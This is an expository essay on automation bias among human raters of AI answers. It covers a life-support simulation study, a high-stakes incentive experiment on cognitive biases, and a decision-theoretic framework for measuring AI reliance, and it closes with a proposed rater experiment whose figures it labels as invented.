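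The last prediction reverses the direction of the error. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a correct one, a rater who can't check should give whichever verdict is more likely to be right. Suppose only 20 percent of the queue is correct, and that 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones are fluent. Even a fluent answer then has only a 43 percent chance of being correct. A rater who wants to save effort should therefore reject everything, while one who defers to machines would keep approving answers. Rejecting everything eliminates over-acceptance, but it also means rejecting every correct answer.

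Two problems could make this test misleading. If raters must explain a rejection in writing but not an approval, approving saves effort whatever the odds, so the researcher would have to make both verdicts equally easy. Raters might also keep approving because they pay too much attention to fluency and too little to the base rate, a mistake they could make just as easily with answers written by people.

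### Approving after seeing the evidence

The clearest evidence against the effort view would come from people who had done the checking and followed the machine anyway. Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found such cases in simulations of a spacecraft's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. Participants could check it by opening the relevant system readings, and the software recorded which ones they opened. After a series of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

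Some participants followed the wrong diagnosis without opening all the readings they needed, which a saving of effort could explain. But others followed it even after opening every reading needed to expose the mistake. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch say this can happen because people notice the contradiction but discount it, or because they look at the reading without taking it in, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing".

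Neither is automatically irrational. Opening a reading takes a click, but comparing it with what the diagnosis implies takes thought, and people can save that effort even after paying for the click. Discounting can be reasonable if people doubt their own reading of the evidence. Suppose the aid is right 98 percent of the time. A participant notices a contradiction in 90 percent of cases where the aid is wrong, but also sees one by mistake in 10 percent of cases where it is right. The odds that the aid is right despite an apparent contradiction are

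(0.98 × 0.10) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90),

or about 5.4 to 1. That participant should usually trust the aid, or at least look again. If they mistakenly saw contradictions only 0.1 percent of the time, the odds would be about 18 to 1 that the aid was wrong, and following it would be a mistake that effort doesn't explain.

These errors may not carry over fully to rating. An operator reads a single value on a control panel, while a rater has to find the relevant sentence on a web page and so has more ways to miss a contradiction without being biased. Operators also have to act on a fault while keeping up with other tasks, whereas a rater with enough time can reread the source. But operators in training learn what each reading should be, and a generalist rater may not know what would count as a contradiction. The comparison is closest when the screen shows a rater one short quotation that plainly conflicts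 with the answer.

### Large bonuses and stubborn errors

If lack of effort caused most errors of judgment, a large enough bonus should remove them. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. In the part with bonuses, each student answered two questions, and the researchers chose one at random for payment. A correct answer to that question earned about $1.30 in some sessions and $130 in others. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income.

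The questions came from classic research on reasoning errors. In one, a bat and ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. In another, 1 percent of women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has about an 8 percent chance of having cancer, but people tend to guess far higher because they neglect the low base rate. In a third kind of question, people had to work out which of four cards they must turn over to test a rule. The base-rate and card questions each had an abstract version and a more familiar one.

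| Task | Seconds per question, small → large bonus | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and a similar puzzle | 157 → 213 | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 303 → 445 | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Base rates, familiar | 369 → 560 | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Four cards, abstract | 175 → 227 | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Four cards, familiar | 106 → 135 | 59% | +2.8 points |

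Students spent about 40 percent longer on each question when the bonus was large, so they cared about the bonus. But only the improvement on the bat-and-ball puzzles was statistically significant. The data rule out gains of more than about 4 points on the two abstract tasks, but not gains of 14 to 18 points on the familiar versions, so the bonus may have helped on those.

A sixth task tested anchoring. Students compared a quantity, such as the minutes light takes to reach Jupiter from the Sun, with a number based on their phone number and year of birth, and then estimated the quantity. The number was obviously irrelevant, but raising it by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the small bonus and 5.1 with the large one. Lieder and colleagues (2018) model anchoring as a rational use of limited time. Their model predicts that people anchor less when more is at stake, which is the kind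 of falsifiable prediction needed for the reply to the objection. Enke and colleagues point out that the results of this task contradict that prediction.

The results also surprised experts. Enke and colleagues asked 68 people with a background in experimental economics to predict the results, and on average they expected performance to be about a quarter better with the large bonus than with the small one.

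The effort view can explain part of this, because many students may not have known how to solve the problems. Within each bonus level, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. If the lowest-scoring students lacked a method, a bonus would not have given them one.

It is harder to explain why the students stopped when they did. Nobody used all of the 100 minutes allowed for the session. If ten more minutes on a question had raised the chance of a correct answer by just 10 percentage points, they would have been worth $6.50 on average, more than the median student's income for a day and a half. Students who stopped must have found the effort very unpleasant, expected it to achieve nothing, or felt sure they were already right. Enke and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but the students reported high confidence in answers that were mostly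 wrong, and the larger bonus barely changed that confidence. Students who felt sure of a wrong answer would see no reason to check it, even with more money at stake.

How far this applies to raters depends on why an answer is hard to judge. When a rater has to look up a date, the proofreading experiment, in which bonuses did help, is a better guide. An answer with a tempting but false solution resembles the bat-and-ball puzzle, where people can disprove the tempting solution by adding up the prices. Higher pay might help there, though more than half of the responses to those puzzles were still wrong with $130 at stake. When an answer rests on a subtle mistake in logic or statistics, the abstract tasks are the closest comparison, and a bonus may make raters spend longer without making them much more accurate.

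Base-rate neglect is the most directly relevant error, because every rater who judges by fluency has to combine that cue with the share of answers that are correct. Raters get far more practice than these students did, but seldom any feedback. The study can establish that some errors persist when the stakes are high, but not that people defer to machines, because none of the tasks involved a machine's advice.

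### Wrong amount of trust, or trust in the wrong answers

Biswas pointed out that even ideal behaviour can count as overreliance. Suppose a person and an AI give different answers to 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right 80 percent of the time on 60 of the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other 40. Someone who could tell the two groups apart, but knew nothing more, should follow the AI on the 60 and their own judgment on the 40. They would be right 76 times, but they would also accept 12 of the AI's 40 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 30 percent by the usual measure.

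Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore measure reliance without looking at which answers turned out to be wrong. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. They then compare four scores:

- *R₀*, the better of always following the AI and always following one's own judgment
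- *R*, the best possible score for someone who makes full use of the available information
- *R_m*, the best possible score for someone who sides with the AI exactly as often as the person did
- *B*, the person's actual score

The room for improvement is *R* − *R₀*. Reliance loss, the loss from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, is

(*R* − *R_m*) / (*R* − *R₀*).

Discrimination loss comes from siding with the AI on the wrong questions. It is

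(*R_m* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*).

In the example, *R₀* is 60, from always following the AI, and *R* is 76. The table compares two people with similar scores.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI, out of 100 | 80 | 60 |
| On the 60 questions where it is better | 55 | 45 |
| On the 40 questions where it is worse | 25 | 15 |
| Correct answers (*B*) | 63 | 61 |
| Best possible at that reliance level (*R_m*) | 68 | 76 |
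| Reliance loss | 50% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 31% | 94% |

Person A would benefit from trusting the AI less. Person B already trusts it the right amount overall but needs help telling the two groups of questions apart. A general warning about the AI's mistakes might make B's judgments worse.

The measure also accounts for how much each choice matters. If a person and an AI are equally likely to be right on every question, the person gets the same expected score by siding with the AI always, never or half the time. Their reliance on the AI could then be far from any particular level without lowering that score.

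Guo and colleagues applied the measure to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations had not improved their results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected overreliance. People did side with the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from poor choices about which questions to side with the AI on.

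In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal decision maker would have gained little by overruling it. Such an experiment can hardly show whether people use their own judgment well. In another experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making people predict first may therefore correct how much they trust an AI without helping them judge when to trust it.

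Neither loss measures bias directly. A high reliance loss could come from an honest mistake about the AI's accuracy, and a high discrimination loss from a lack of knowledge. The benchmark also doesn't account for the effort of checking. A rater who sensibly skips most checks will have trouble telling good answers from bad, which raises discrimination loss.

The best possible score is also hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written answers. If a researcher sets the benchmark by looking up the right choice in each case, it relies on information that nobody could have had, which exaggerates the losses. Guo and colleagues used this upper limit for their main results, then confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases.

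### An experiment on raters

A researcher could add remedies one at a time to estimate both losses for raters and how much of each comes from saving effort. The measure needs a small change because raters approve or reject an answer and usually don't have their own. Approving counts as siding with the model, and *R₀* becomes the better of approving everything and rejecting everything.

Suppose the queue contains 60 correct and 40 wrong answers, equally fluent, each with a source that settles the matter. The researcher has already measured the cost of a complete check at $1.20. Raters are randomly assigned to four groups:

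- Group 1 works under ordinary terms, with a piece rate and no information about the queue.
- Group 2 also learns that 60 percent of the answers are correct.
- Group 3 learns this too, and earns $5 for each correct verdict, with no time limit.
- Group 4 has the same terms as group 3 but must complete a check before each verdict, by marking the sentence in the source that settles the question.

If a check finds 85 percent of errors, it is worth $1.70 to raters in group 3 (0.4 × 0.85 × $5), more than it costs them. Raters who skip it are worse off by their own standards. The results in the table are invented, but the losses follow from them. *R* is 100 because the sources settle every question, and *R₀* is 60.

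| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved, out of 60 | 52 | 46 | 52 | 56 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 40 | 28 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
| Over-acceptance | 70% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Correct verdicts, out of 100 | 64 | 66 | 80 | 90 |
| Reliance loss | 50% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Discrimination loss | 40% | 70% | 40% | 20% |

Telling raters about the queue reduces over-acceptance by 20 points, which suggests that they had overestimated the model. But their verdicts hardly improve, because they become more suspicious of every answer, including the correct ones, and most of the reliance loss turns into discrimination loss. Measuring only over-acceptance would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of the information.

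The bonus and the extra time remove another 20 points, which are the errors raters had accepted to save effort or because they had no time. They also cut the discrimination loss by 30 points, because raters now look at the evidence. Requiring the check removes 15 more. Saving effort can't explain those errors, since the check was worth the measured effort. They may come from deference or habit, but raters may also have underestimated how many errors a check would find, so the researcher should ask them to estimate this beforehand.

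The last 15 points remain even after a complete check. If raters also write down what the marked sentence says, the researcher can separate those who misread it from those who understood it and approved the answer anyway. Only the second group resembles the operators who discounted a contradiction.

The sizes of these shares depend on the order in which the researcher adds the remedies. A bonus might have a larger or smaller effect on raters who still overestimate the model, so the full experiment would need a group that gets the bonus but not the information. About 120 independent verdicts on wrong answers in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall from 30 to 15 percent, but the researcher would need more because verdicts from the same rater tend to be similar.

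Another group of raters would judge the same answers under the same conditions, but believe that people had written them. If this group approves fewer wrong answers than raters who believe an AI wrote them, those raters are deferring to the AI. If it approves just as many, the errors that saving effort doesn't explain come from a general weakness in judging text rather than automation bias.
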